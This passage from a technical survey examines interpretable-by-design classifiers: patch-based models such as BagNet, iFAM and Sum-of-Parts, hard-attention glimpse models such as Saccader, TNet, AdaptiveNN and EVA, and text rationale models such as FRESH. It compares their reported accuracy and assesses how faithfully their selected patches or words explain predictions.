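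The highest-scoring patches show that BagNet often recognises a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognises book jackets by the text on them, so it confuses them with T-shirts and websites that have writing on them. It classified one photograph labelled "cleaver" as "Granny Smith" because pieces of green cucumber had apple-like edges. A reader can trace each of these errors to particular patches. It is harder to explain how a patch gets its score, because a deep network still computes the score from the 33×33 pixels.

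Because the scores add up, blanking out two regions more than one patch-width apart changes a logit by the sum of their separate effects. Brendel and Bethge tested how closely ordinary networks match this behavior. VGG-16, an older network, showed few interactions between image parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger ones.

They also used BagNet's heatmaps to decide which parts of an image to hide from other networks. Hiding the 100 small squares ranked highest by the 17-pixel BagNet's map lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.26. The best of four post-hoc methods, all of which had access to ResNet-50, lowered it only to 0.38. This suggests that ordinary networks rely on much of the same local evidence as BagNets. It is also a reason to be careful with deletion scores, because a map computed without access to ResNet-50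 scored better than the maps meant to explain it.

Saccader, a hard-attention classifier, uses BagNet as a component to compute patch features, so that the patches Saccader selects really are separate.

### A transformer whose patches do not read each other

The equivalent restriction for a transformer is to remove attention between patches and let only the class token read them. Each patch token then depends on its own pixels and its position. If the class token simply adds up what it reads, with no nonlinear step before the final scores, the logit of class c is again a sum over patches:

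z_c = constant + Σ_l Σ_j α_lj (w_c · V_l x_lj)

Here x_lj is the token of patch j at layer l, V_l is the matrix that layer l applies to that token when the class token attends to it, and α_lj is the attention weight.

This is a weaker form of locality than BagNet's. The content of each term comes from one patch, but its weight also depends on other patches. Softmax normalizes the weights across patches, and from the second layer on, the weights also depend on information the class token has already received from other patches. Changing the background could therefore change the contribution score of the bird's head. The restriction also removes the transformer's usual way of combining an ear and a snout into evidence for a dog before that information reaches the class token.

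### Masking the input and running the network again

Instead of keeping every patch separate, a model can choose a region and then start over with only that region. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, built such a model, called iFAM, on the lesson of the earlier masking experiments. Write f_sel for the selector, f_pred for the predictor and m for the masking step. The two arrangements are

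- Late masking: z = m(f_pred(x), f_sel(x))
- Early masking: z = f_pred(m(x, f_sel(x)))

In iFAM, the first stage looks at the whole image and divides it into a background and up to K object parts, guided only by class labels and constraints on what a part can look like. It discards the background and merges the parts into a binary mask. The second stage is a separate transformer that starts from the raw image. Each layer adds −∞ to the attention score between two tokens if either is outside the mask. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the softmax gives those pairs a weight of exactly zero, so masked tokens cannot influence the result at any depth. A straight-through estimator passes gradients back to the first stage.

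The researchers removed parts of the design to see which mattered. They tested on CUB, CUB birds with swapped backgrounds, and MetaShift, a cat-or-dog task whose training photos mostly show dogs outdoors and cats indoors. For MetaShift, the table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of images.

| Version, with K = 4 unless stated | CUB | Swapped backgrounds | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
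| Full model | 90.1% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Soft masks | 90.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| One region, no constraints on shape | 90.3% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No second stage | 89.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from running a second network on the masked input. Making the masks strictly hard adds only 0.4 and 2.3 points on the two more difficult tests. This comparison probably understates the benefit of hard masks, because training had already pushed the soft masks close to 0 or 1. Hard masks are still necessary for the guarantee, since any weight above zero lets some background through.

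An ordinary ViT-B, fine-tuned on CUB, scored 91.6% on the original photographs and 68.4% on swapped backgrounds. The constraint lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the original photographs and raised it by almost 18 points on swapped backgrounds. Many chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a chest tube, so Aniraj and colleagues tested on images without that cue. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The late-masking model scored 48.1%, slightly worse than guessing, and iFAM scored 65.9%.

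The guarantee is incomplete because the first stage still processes the whole input, so the shape or position of the mask can leak the label. The selector can also select the wrong parts. With K = 8 on MetaShift, one part consistently covered indoor furnishings, and worst-group accuracy was only 78.8%. Because each part keeps roughly the same meaning across images, the researchers could spot this part by eye and switch it off in every image, which raised worst-group accuracy to 81.7%. The second pass adds an estimated 30% to the computation if the software skips the masked tokens, and more if it doesn't.

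### AIM masks features, not pixels

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, in *AIM*, also train a network to produce zero-and-one masks from class labels alone, but they put the masks in a different place. An ordinary convolutional network first processes the whole image without any mask. A second pathway then runs back from its last stage towards earlier ones. At each stage l it computes

O_l = T_l(S_l(x)) ⊙ B_l

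where S_l(x) is the grid of features from the unmasked network, T_l is some further processing, B_l is the mask and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The model adds up the masked grids from the different stages and classifies from the total.

The masks delete features, but the remaining features come from S_l(x), which has already mixed in information from their surroundings. AIM is therefore a form of late masking, and its masks do not block background information. The module that predicts each mask also uses an average over the whole grid. Alshami and colleagues describe the result as "what you see causes what you get", which is true for positions on the feature grid but not for regions of the photograph.

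AIM nonetheless made a ConvNeXt network much more robust to misleading backgrounds. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds, AIM raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to between 73.6% and 78.1%, depending on the settings, when every training photograph showed the bird in its usual habitat. When 5% of the training photographs broke this pattern, AIM raised it from 81.6% to between 90.7% and 92.7%. On TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds linked to each species change between training and testing, AIM raised accuracy from 59.5% to as much as 77.4%.

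One test of whether the network had learned to use the bird was the share of a post-hoc heatmap that fell inside the bird's outline. This share usually rose, in the best case from 57.2% to 68.5% on the harder version of Waterbirds. But with one group of settings on the easier version, it fell from 68.3% to 63.0% even though worst-group accuracy rose by 9 points. Better accuracy on unusual backgrounds therefore doesn't prove that the network relies more on the bird.

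Alshami and colleagues also tried a stricter design in which each masked grid was the only input to the next stage, so that deleted features could not return. On CUB, its accuracy was 72.8% and 84.0% in two configurations, compared with 88.8% and 88.7% for AIM. The masks tended to stay fully open, despite a penalty meant to close them. iFAM avoids a similar drop in accuracy by running a separate selector first, so the problem may be that the stricter design has to discard features before it has processed enough of the input to identify the useful ones.

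### Adding up groups of patches

BagNet scores each patch separately, and iFAM gives one score to everything it selects. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two by predicting from several groups of patches and adding the results. The paper supports this choice with a mathematical argument against scoring features one at a time.

Suppose an output is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. For an input with both features, an explanation assigns them contributions a and b. Inserting either feature alone into an empty input leaves the output at 0, and inserting both raises it to 1. To match this, a and b must each be 0, but a + b must be 1. No pair of numbers meets all three conditions, and the total error, |a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|, is always at least 1. If the explanation can instead assign a contribution of 1 to the pair as a group, the error is zero.

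You and colleagues prove a general version. For a sum of m products of features, m groups are enough to bring the error to zero. With single-feature contributions, the error stays above zero, and they calculate that it grows exponentially with the number of features. This error is a total over all subsets of the features, and the number of subsets grows even faster, so the average error per subset shrinks. For the two-product function in their theorem with 12 features, setting every contribution to zero gives a total error of 32 over 4,096 subsets, an average of less than 0.01.

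The theorem is also more about explanations than accuracy. In the models it covers, the coefficient on each feature may depend on the whole input. A model could therefore output the right answer for the two-feature example and still have feature contributions that mislead anyone who adds or removes a feature.

In their model, a trained attention module forms up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the patches. An existing classifier, which is not retrained, then runs once on each group with everything else masked out. A second module uses sparsemax to give the groups weights, many of them zero, and the model adds up the weighted predictions. Each group's prediction depends only on the pixels in that group and the shape of the mask.

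On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 50.1% for BagNet and 9.7% for the unmodified classifier. Part of the lead over BagNet comes from the stronger vision transformer inside Sum-of-Parts, so the 17-point gap with that same transformer better measures how much the constraint reduces accuracy. Some of the gap may arise because the transformer's weights are fixed and it has to classify images with four-fifths of their content missing. On a reading-comprehension task, the error rate rose less, from 31.8% to 36.6%. Using twenty groups also requires running the classifier twenty times, although accuracy levelled off at five groups.

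The modules that form and weight the groups have information about the whole image, so label leakage is again possible. You et al. tested for it by training a separate network to guess the class from the masks alone, without the pixels. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance. The same test on masks built from two post-hoc methods gave 13.4% and 10.7%. This is good evidence that the shapes of the groups do not reveal the class, but the test did not cover the weights on the groups.

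### Evidence that no single patch contains

Brendel and Bethge point out that for BagNet, five loose wheels are stronger evidence of a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Each wheel adds to the bicycle score, whether or not a frame connects them. Rearranging the patches of an image leaves the score unchanged.

A network that adds up separate scores for each patch cannot make some distinctions. Suppose it has to decide from photographs whether a person's eyes point in the same direction, where each eye looks left or right and no patch is large enough to show both. Turning the second eye from left to right must lower the score for "aligned" if the first eye looks left, and raise it if the first eye looks right. But because the network scores the eyes separately, that turn always changes the total by the same amount. A classifier with one score per word fails on "not" for the same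 reason.

iFAM can handle the task if its mask includes both eyes, because the second network is free to compare them. Sum-of-Parts can handle it if one group contains both. In either case the model gives a single score to the whole selected region, and a reader learns that the answer came from somewhere in that region but not that it came from comparing the eyes.

How often such relations matter depends on the task, and Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to find out. A BagNet's accuracy at a given patch size is a lower bound on what evidence of that size can achieve. Patch-level evidence does well on ImageNet partly because classifying its images rarely requires anything else. Enlarging the patches from 17 to 33 pixels adds 7.1 points of top-5 accuracy, and removing the limit adds only about 5 more. Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs in a way that preserved local textures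 but destroyed overall shapes. People found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

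## Image classifiers that decide from a few selected patches

If small patches contain most of the evidence needed to classify ImageNet images, a hard-attention classifier may need only a few of them, called glimpses. How much the glimpses explain the classifier's decision depends on what other input it receives. Several of the designs below also give it a blurred view of the whole image.

### The first glimpse models

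*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) introduced the recurrent attention model (RAM), which moves a small window over an image. At each step, RAM crops a glimpse, turns it into a vector and updates an internal state with it. One small network computes a centre from the state and draws the next location at random around it. Another classifies the image after the last glimpse. REINFORCE trains the location network, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and ordinary backpropagation trains the rest.

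On handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, RAM had an error rate of 1.29% with six glimpses of 8×8 pixels, about the same as the 1.35% of a simple network that took the whole image as input. On 60×60 images with fragments of other digits scattered around, RAM had an error rate of 5.23%, compared with 7.83% for a convolutional network of similar size. Each glimpse in this second experiment consisted of three nested squares, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, all shrunk to the same size. The widest square could cover 64% of the image at low resolution, so the experiment only partly fits Mnih and colleagues' suggestion that RAM copes with clutter by leaving it out of its glimpses.

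Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, extended RAM to images with several objects. Their model, DRAM, starts with a low-resolution view of the whole image, which helps it choose where to look first. To stop the network from classifying from this view alone, without learning to use the glimpses, they gave it two recurrent layers. The upper layer receives the low-resolution view and chooses locations, while the classifier reads only the lower layer, which receives only glimpses.

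DRAM read house numbers from street photographs with an error rate of 3.9%, compared with 3.96% for the best convolutional network. The 3.9% came from two DRAM models, one reading forwards and one backwards, averaged over many sampled glimpse paths. A single model with a single path had an error rate of 5.1%.

### Inside Saccader

Hard attention remained difficult to train on varied photographs until *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) combined it with BagNet's small receptive fields. The model has three components.

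The patch network is a BagNet in which each final vector depends on a square of 77×77 pixels. Neighbouring squares are offset by 8 pixels, so a 224×224 image has 19 × 19 = 361 possible locations. The network computes a logit for each of the 1,000 classes at every location.

The attention network takes the same patch vectors and mixes in information from their surroundings to produce a second set of features, intended to show where to look. Saccader combines these with the patch features into one vector f_j of 512 numbers for each location j.

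The third component, the Saccader cell, chooses the locations one at a time. It keeps a record C_j, which is 1 if the model has already used location j and 0 otherwise. At each step the cell first computes a weighted average of the vectors f_j over all unused locations. A softmax over the 512 entries of this average gives a vector h, which shows which features matter most at this step. The cell then scores every location:

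R_j = f_j · h − 100,000 × C_j

A second softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The penalty of 100,000 makes the probability of a used location effectively zero, so the cell never picks the same location twice. After training, the model takes the location with the highest score.

The final prediction averages the logits at the chosen locations l_1 to l_T:

z_c = (z_c(l_1) + … + z_c(l_T)) / T

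This is a class activation map restricted to a few positions, each of which depends on a region of known size. The following invented example has three glimpses and two classes.

| Glimpse | Logit for "sparrow" | Logit for "finch" |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3 | 5 |
| Wing | 4 | 4 |
| Bird feeder | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 4.33 | 3.67 |

The model predicts "sparrow" because of the bird feeder, as the table shows. Without that glimpse, the averages would be 3.5 and 4.5, and the model would predict "finch". A person who knows birds could spot this error without analyzing the network further. The decomposition is exact and local, and it gives separate evidence for each class, so it meets the first three of the five tests for an inspectable part.

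### Three training stages

Because REINFORCE learns slowly from a random start, Saccader's training first gives the selector a better starting point, using only class labels.

1. The patch network learns to classify from the average of the logits at all 361 locations. No selection takes place yet.
2. With the patch network fixed, the selector learns to list locations in order of their largest logit for any class. Training covers the first 12 locations in this order.
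3. The whole model trains with six glimpses. REINFORCE adjusts the selector, with a reward of 1 if the final prediction is correct, while the ordinary classification loss adjusts the patch network. Two sampled sequences per image and a baseline equal to the average accuracy reduce the variance.

The second stage trains the selector to find patches that the patch network classifies confidently, whether or not it classifies them correctly. Only the third stage rewards combinations of patches that lead to the correct class. Elsayed and colleagues found that removing either the second stage or the attention network lowered accuracy.

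### What Saccader's selection costs

Saccader's best result comes from a version that adds NASNet, a larger and more accurate classifier. Saccader chooses six locations on a 224×224 copy of the image, and NASNet classifies the matching crops from a 331×331 copy. On ImageNet, this version's first guess was right for 75.03% of images (top-1 accuracy), and the right label was among its first five guesses for 91.19% (top-5 accuracy). NASNet processed 29.5% of the image.

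The 29.5% measures how much of the image the prediction is based on, not how much is processed, because Saccader's patch network processes the whole image to choose the crops. The figure also shows that the glimpses overlap heavily, since each covers about 12% of the image and six without overlap would cover about 70%. The cell excludes only the exact locations it has already used, so it can still choose one 8 pixels away, and the six patches should not be counted as six independent pieces of evidence.

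To measure the cost in accuracy, it is better to compare the basic Saccader, without NASNet, with full-image networks. Elsayed and colleagues give these figures for a random subset of 3,906 ImageNet images:

| Model | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole image | 76.7% |
| BagNet with 77-pixel patches, all locations | 72.0% |
| Saccader | 70.1% |
| DRAM, adapted to 77-pixel glimpses | 66.6% |

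Saccader scores 6.6 points below ResNet-50. Limiting the receptive field accounts for 4.7 of these points, and using only selected patches accounts for the other 1.9. The NASNet version narrows the gap to ResNet-50, but it uses a stronger classifier and larger images. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that it still lags behind the best full-image models.

Saccader's learned selection of patches gave higher accuracy than three simpler rules, even when the selected patches covered the same amount of the image. Random selection was inaccurate with few patches and improved slowly as more were added. A greedy rule that chose the patches with the largest logits was much more accurate than random selection with few patches, but its choices clustered around a few features, so adding more helped little. Choosing patches with strong edges also worked poorly.

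The researchers also blacked out the patches Saccader selected and gave the rest of the image to a separately trained ResNet-50. ResNet-50's accuracy fell more than when they blacked out patches chosen by the other methods. This shows that Saccader finds regions that are generally useful for recognising the object. It doesn't show how Saccader makes its own predictions, because ResNet-50 took no part in them. No such test is needed to show that Saccader's predictions depend on its selected patches, because the averaging formula guarantees it.

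The formula does not show why Saccader chose those patches. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that the selection remains difficult to interpret because the attention network has access to the whole image, even though the classifier's input is restricted. In the bird example, the selector could have inferred "sparrow" from the background and then picked the feeder because it supported that answer. The table would show the feeder's effect on the logits but not the background's effect on the choice. Pixels outside the selected patches can therefore still affect the prediction by influencing which patches are selected, and label leakage remains possible.

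Limiting Saccader to a few patches did not protect it from deliberate manipulation either. Pixel changes too small for people to notice reduced its accuracy to below 1%.

### TNet and large images

Saccader needs about as much computation with two glimpses as with thirty, because it computes features across the whole image before selecting patches. *Hard-Attention for Scalable Image Classification* (Papadopoulos, Korus and Memon, 2021) reversed this order with TNet, a model that starts from a small copy of the image and processes fine detail only in the regions it selects.

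TNet first shrinks the whole image, for example from 896×896 pixels to 224×224, and computes a feature vector and a coarse grid of features. A location module scores the regions of the grid and selects some. TNet crops these regions from the original image, resizes each to 224×224 and processes it with the same network. It can repeat the procedure within each crop to reach full resolution. It then adds information about position and scale to the feature vectors, averages them and uses the average to classify the image. The amount of computation grows with the number of selected regions rather than the size of the image.

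TNet learns which regions to select with a form of REINFORCE. When a model selects several regions at once and predicts correctly, plain REINFORCE makes all of them more likely to be selected, including any that missed the object. To address this, Papadopoulos and colleagues also classify from each region's vector separately and reward each region according to its own prediction. Without this addition, accuracy on ImageNet with three regions fell from 74.41% to 67.33%.

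On large satellite photographs of 62 kinds of site, an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 network processing all 896×896 pixels reached 70.6% accuracy and took 12.2 milliseconds per image. TNet used the same kind of network on four selected regions and the small copy of the image, and reached 72.2% in 4.7 milliseconds with less than a third of the memory. It processed less than 12.5% of the image at full resolution.

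These results are weaker evidence that TNet's selections are informative. On the satellite images, TNet mostly selected regions at the centre, where nearly all the objects were. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a correct heuristic for the data, but note that it does not depend on the image's content. On ImageNet and bird photographs, the selected regions did vary with the content.

TNet also drops the restriction that DRAM and Saccader place on the classifier, because the small copy of the whole image contributes to the prediction. The table shows how much this matters on ImageNet, where the small copy and each selected region measured 77×77 pixels. The last column gives billions of arithmetic operations per image.

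| Model and input to the classifier | Top-1 accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 8 patches | 67.5% | 5.6 |
| DRAM, 20 patches | 65.2% | 13.0 |
| Saccader, 6 patches | 70.3% | 19.5 |
| Saccader, 20 patches | 72.0% | 19.5 |
| BagNet, all 77-pixel patches | 73.4% | 18.4 |
| TNet, small copy only | 67.3% | 1.8 |
| TNet, small copy and 2 patches | 74.1% | 5.4 |
| TNet, small copy and 5 patches | 74.6% | 10.8 |

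With two patches, TNet is more accurate than BagNet and needs less than a third of the computation. But TNet reaches 67.3% accuracy from the small copy of the whole image alone. When Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the small copy's features from the final average, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 68.0% with two patches and from 74.6% to 71.1% with five. The patches therefore contain evidence for the class, but showing only the patches leaves out what the small copy contributes. If the final classifier is linear, a reader can separate these contributions, because the logit is a sum of one term for the small copy and one for each patch.

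### AdaptiveNN

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, developed the idea further in a model called AdaptiveNN, which also decides how many patches to use. It starts with a glance at a small copy of the image, which gives an initial state s_0. Each later step processes one patch l_t and updates the state:

s_t = Ψ(s_(t−1), f(l_t))

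Here f is a large image network and Ψ is the update. One small network uses the state to choose the next location. Another estimates V(s_t), the expected benefit of processing more patches, and the model stops when this estimate is at or below a chosen threshold. Operators can reduce computation without retraining the model by raising the threshold, which makes it stop earlier.

The training method extends the REINFORCE approach of the earlier models. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected loss splits into one term that trains the image network on the patches it received and another that trains the selector with the negative of the loss as its reward. The estimate V also serves as the baseline. In their comparison, REINFORCE-type training clearly outperformed Gumbel-softmax, which did little better than placing the patches at random. Jang and colleagues found that Gumbel-softmax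 did better when filling in digits, so the best estimator seems to depend on the task.

AdaptiveNN matched full-image networks of the same type with far less computation. DeiT-S, a vision transformer, reached at most 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet, using 15.5 billion operations per image. AdaptiveNN with the same transformer performed on par with it using 2.86 billion. In recognising small speed-limit signs in road scenes, it equalled a ResNet-50's 90.2% accuracy with 28 times less computation. AdaptiveNN thus avoids Saccader's loss of accuracy, but it also drops Saccader's restriction on what reaches the classifier.

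Wang and colleagues present the patches as a way to understand the model's decisions. AdaptiveNN learned to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from labels for the whole image, and in the examples they show, its patches fall on areas that radiologists had marked as diseased. It also ranked diseased X-rays above healthy ones more reliably than the full-image network did. A doctor could use such patches to find the suspicious area, but not to tell how much that area affected the decision, because the final state combines the glance and all the patches in a way that does not split into separate contributions. The glance covers the whole scene at low resolution, so Wang and colleagues' statement that the model never takes in a scene in its entirety is true only at high resolution.

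### EVA and the choice of baseline

Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *EVA*, used hard attention to study how accuracy relates to human-like gaze. EVA takes 12 glimpses, each with a sharp 8×8 crop and a coarser 16×16 surround. Like DRAM, it has two recurrent layers, one for choosing locations and one for classifying. It adds three components:

- A convolutional network extracts features from the sharp crop.
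- A variance control makes the next location more random when the model's recent errors differ from its long-run average. After training, when labels are unavailable, it uses changes in the model's own predictions instead.
- A gate controls how much each new glimpse changes the classifying layer.

EVA reached 79.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a ResNet-18 that processed the whole image reached 78.0%. Networks like ResNet-18 exceed 90% with ordinary training, so this comparison does not show that hard attention outperforms full-image classification. Pan and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 from scratch with the same optimiser settings as every other model in the comparison, and these settings evidently did not suit it. They also trained each model with a single random seed, so the 1.8-point difference could be partly due to chance.

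The restriction on the input is mild for CIFAR-10 because its images are only 32×32 pixels. Twelve sharp crops contain 768 pixels in total, compared with 1,024 in the whole image, and each coarse surround covers a quarter of the image. A harder test used ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet whose photographs are larger than CIFAR-10's. EVA with a pretrained MobileNet reached 71.9% accuracy. The same MobileNet reached 80.4% on whole images with a quarter of EVA's computation, and a version of Saccader built on it reached 75.9% with four times EVA's computation.

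### Stronger features and less human-like gaze

Pan and colleagues compared EVA's sequence of locations with recordings of where people looked in the same CIFAR-10 images. People tend to look at the centre, where the object usually is, so a model that always picks the centre can score well without responding to the image. To correct for this, their gaze score combines four measures of similarity and subtracts what a model would get by always picking the centre. It then adds up to 0.1 for human-like movement, such as jumps between locations that are similar in length to people's.

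| Version | Accuracy | Gaze score |
|---|---|---|
| EVA without the convolutional network | 62.4% | 0.057 |
| EVA with only the convolutional network | 70.0% | −0.023 |
| Full EVA | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| EVA with a pretrained MobileNet | 76.1% | 0.080 |

The version with only the convolutional network was more accurate than the version without it, but its gaze was less like people's. Pan and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They attribute it to the network's strong features, which reduce its need to look in informative places. If it can recognise a cat from almost any crop, the reward hardly depends on the location, so REINFORCE gives the selector little signal about where to look. Vashisht and Ramaswamy found a similar problem with soft attention.

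The results in the table show that stronger features can make gaze less human-like, depending on the rest of the design, but they don't establish a general trade-off. Adding the variance control and the gate to the convolutional network raised both accuracy and the gaze score. The pretrained MobileNet, which should provide stronger features, gave the most human-like gaze.

The gaze scores are also very small. Full EVA scores 0.064 in total, and human-like movement alone can contribute up to 0.1. EVA could therefore get this score even if the locations it chose were no closer to where people look than the centre of the image is.

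### Why human-like gaze is not faithfulness

AdaptiveNN provides stronger evidence of human-like gaze. Wang and colleagues tested it on photographs with viewing positions from about 60 people. On a scale where random locations score 0 and an average single viewer scores 1, AdaptiveNN, trained only to classify ImageNet, scored above 1, while class activation maps and fixed rules for placing the patches scored at most 0.4. In another experiment, 39 judges compared pairs of viewing patterns and tried to identify the one from a machine. They were right 50–51% of the time when the machine's pattern came from AdaptiveNN, which is no better than guessing, and at least 80% of the time when it was random.

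This is evidence that the patches are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not that they are faithful. Two models could select identical patches even if one classified from the patches and the other from a blurred copy of the whole image. They would get the same gaze score and fool the same judges, but the patches would explain only the first model's predictions.

A faithful selection of patches can also look wrong to people. BagNet often recognises a tench by the angler's fingers. A hard-attention model that did the same should select the fingers, which would show users a weakness they need to know about. Training it to select the fish, as a person would, might hide the weakness without removing it if the classifier also received information from elsewhere in the image.

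The places people look at are not necessarily the most useful ones for a classifier. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, selected patches without training a selector. They passed the whole image through DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, and found the position that received the most attention from the class token. They kept a square around it, blocked that area on the attention map and repeated the step up to ten times. A second run of DINO then processed only the selected squares, so the rest of the image could influence the prediction only through the selection. The model recovered most of its full-image accuracy with less than half of the pixels, but needed nearly all of them to recover the rest.

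Dallain and colleagues then replaced DINO's attention map with the output of UNISAL, a model trained on recordings of human gaze. UNISAL is better than DINO's attention at predicting where people look, but accuracy was about 5 points lower with UNISAL's selections. DINO's selections covered more of the image, which could explain part of this difference, but they also worked better when a separate ResNet-50 classified a single fixed-size crop. DINO had trained on ImageNet and UNISAL mainly on gaze data, so a gaze model trained on ImageNet might close the gap.

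More images were classified correctly after at least one of the ten steps than when DINO processed the whole image. Picking the right step requires knowing the correct class, so this result can't be used to improve accuracy. It shows that additional patches can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the explanation of a prediction includes when the model stopped as well as which patches it selected.

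A more direct way to test whether a model's selection matters is to change the selection and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Pan and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the locations that trained models would have chosen and measuring the models' accuracy.

| Locations used | RAM | DRAM | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 61.6% | 62.2% | 79.8% |
| The model's own, in shuffled order | 61.3% | 61.9% | 71.3% |
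| Random | 43.5% | 38.4% | 70.5% |
| Always the centre | 45.1% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Always one corner | 12.8% | 11.6% | 19.6% |

Using random locations lowers accuracy by about 18 points for RAM and 24 for DRAM, but only 9 for EVA. EVA, the most accurate of the three, therefore depends least on its learned choice of locations. Shuffling the order of the glimpses hurts only EVA, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the order is meaningful. This also makes EVA harder to inspect. Its own locations in the wrong order are hardly better than random ones, so a picture of the selected patches without their order omits information the prediction depends on. Saccader averages the logits of its chosen patches, so their order doesn't affect its prediction.

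## Selecting words first and predicting second

Text classifiers can divide the work as the glimpse models do. A selector reads the whole text and keeps a few words, called a rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The predictor receives the words themselves rather than an encoder's vectors, so the dropped words can affect the prediction only by influencing which words the selector keeps.

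### Penalties on length and scatter

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a model on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. The selector is a recurrent network that reads the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept. A random draw then produces a mask z, with z_t = 1 if the model keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The predictor estimates the rating y, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average, over many draws, of

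cost = (predicted rating − y)² + λ_1 Σ_t z_t + λ_2 Σ_t |z_t − z_(t−1)|

Minimizing the squared error trains the selector to keep words that are sufficient for the prediction. The λ_1 term penalizes each word kept, and the λ_2 term penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Suppose λ_1 is 0.0003 and λ_2 is twice that, as in some of Lei and colleagues' runs. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a review add 3 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0021 to the loss. Three separate words add 3 × 0.0003 + 6 × 0.0006 = 0.0045. Selecting the separate words is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.0024, which is a lot given that their best network had an average error of only 0.0087 when it read the full text.

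An average review of 145 words has more than 10^43 possible masks, too many to enumerate, so Lei and colleagues trained the selector with REINFORCE. They tested it on about 1,000 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it described. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the selector kept came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of the words that a soft-attention model weighted most. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. This measure of precision is lenient because it counts any word in the right sentence as correct, including words such as "the".

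When the model kept only a small share of the words, the error in its predicted ratings was close to the error with the full text. Another task was to find similar questions on a forum for Ubuntu users. Rationales with about 12% of the words scored 54.6 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question. This difference doesn't clearly show that selection helped, because the selector could also take words from the question's title, and the title alone scored 60.0.

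### A gate with a gradient

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with a gate that backpropagation can pass through. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, and the model computes the gate in three steps:

1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
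2. Stretch the range slightly in both directions, for example with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Clip the result: h = min(1, max(0, t)).

The model multiplies the word's vector by the gate h. If a and b are both 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gates of 0, 0.575 and 1. The gate is exactly 0 in about 16% of draws and exactly 1 in about 21%. As with Gumbel-softmax, training doesn't need REINFORCE. The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, so the model can be trained to keep about a chosen share of the words.

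On the beer reviews, this model's precision was 98.1% for appearance and 89.8% for palate. On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, it kept about 40% of the words and classified 45.8% of sentences correctly. A version trained with REINFORCE reached 42.2%, and a network given all the words reached 47.4%.

A word's gate can be 0, 1 or something in between, and after training the model uses whichever of these three outcomes is most likely. A partial gate lets the word in at partial strength. Dropped words are still completely absent, but with a partial gate the selector also passes the predictor a number, which a list of highlighted words doesn't show.

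### Training the two parts separately

Joint training causes problems of its own. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyses one of them, in which the predictor adapts to whatever words the selector currently keeps, so that even a poor selection comes to look like the best one. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided joint training with a method called FRESH:

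1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts, and score each word by its attention weight or gradient.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken span, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept words only.

FRESH avoids the dispute over attention because the classifier that makes the final prediction receives only the words selected using the attention weights. Those weights may still explain the first classifier poorly.

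Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the two earlier designs, rebuilding all of them on BERT, a pretrained transformer. The table shows F1 scores for the best variant of each method.

| Task and share of words kept | Full text | REINFORCE selector | Differentiable gates | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News topics, 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
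| Results of medical trials, 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | not reported | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension, 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH loses only one point on the two tasks where it keeps the most words (20–30% of the text, or about 60 to 220 words). It loses nine points on single sentences, where 20% is three or four words.

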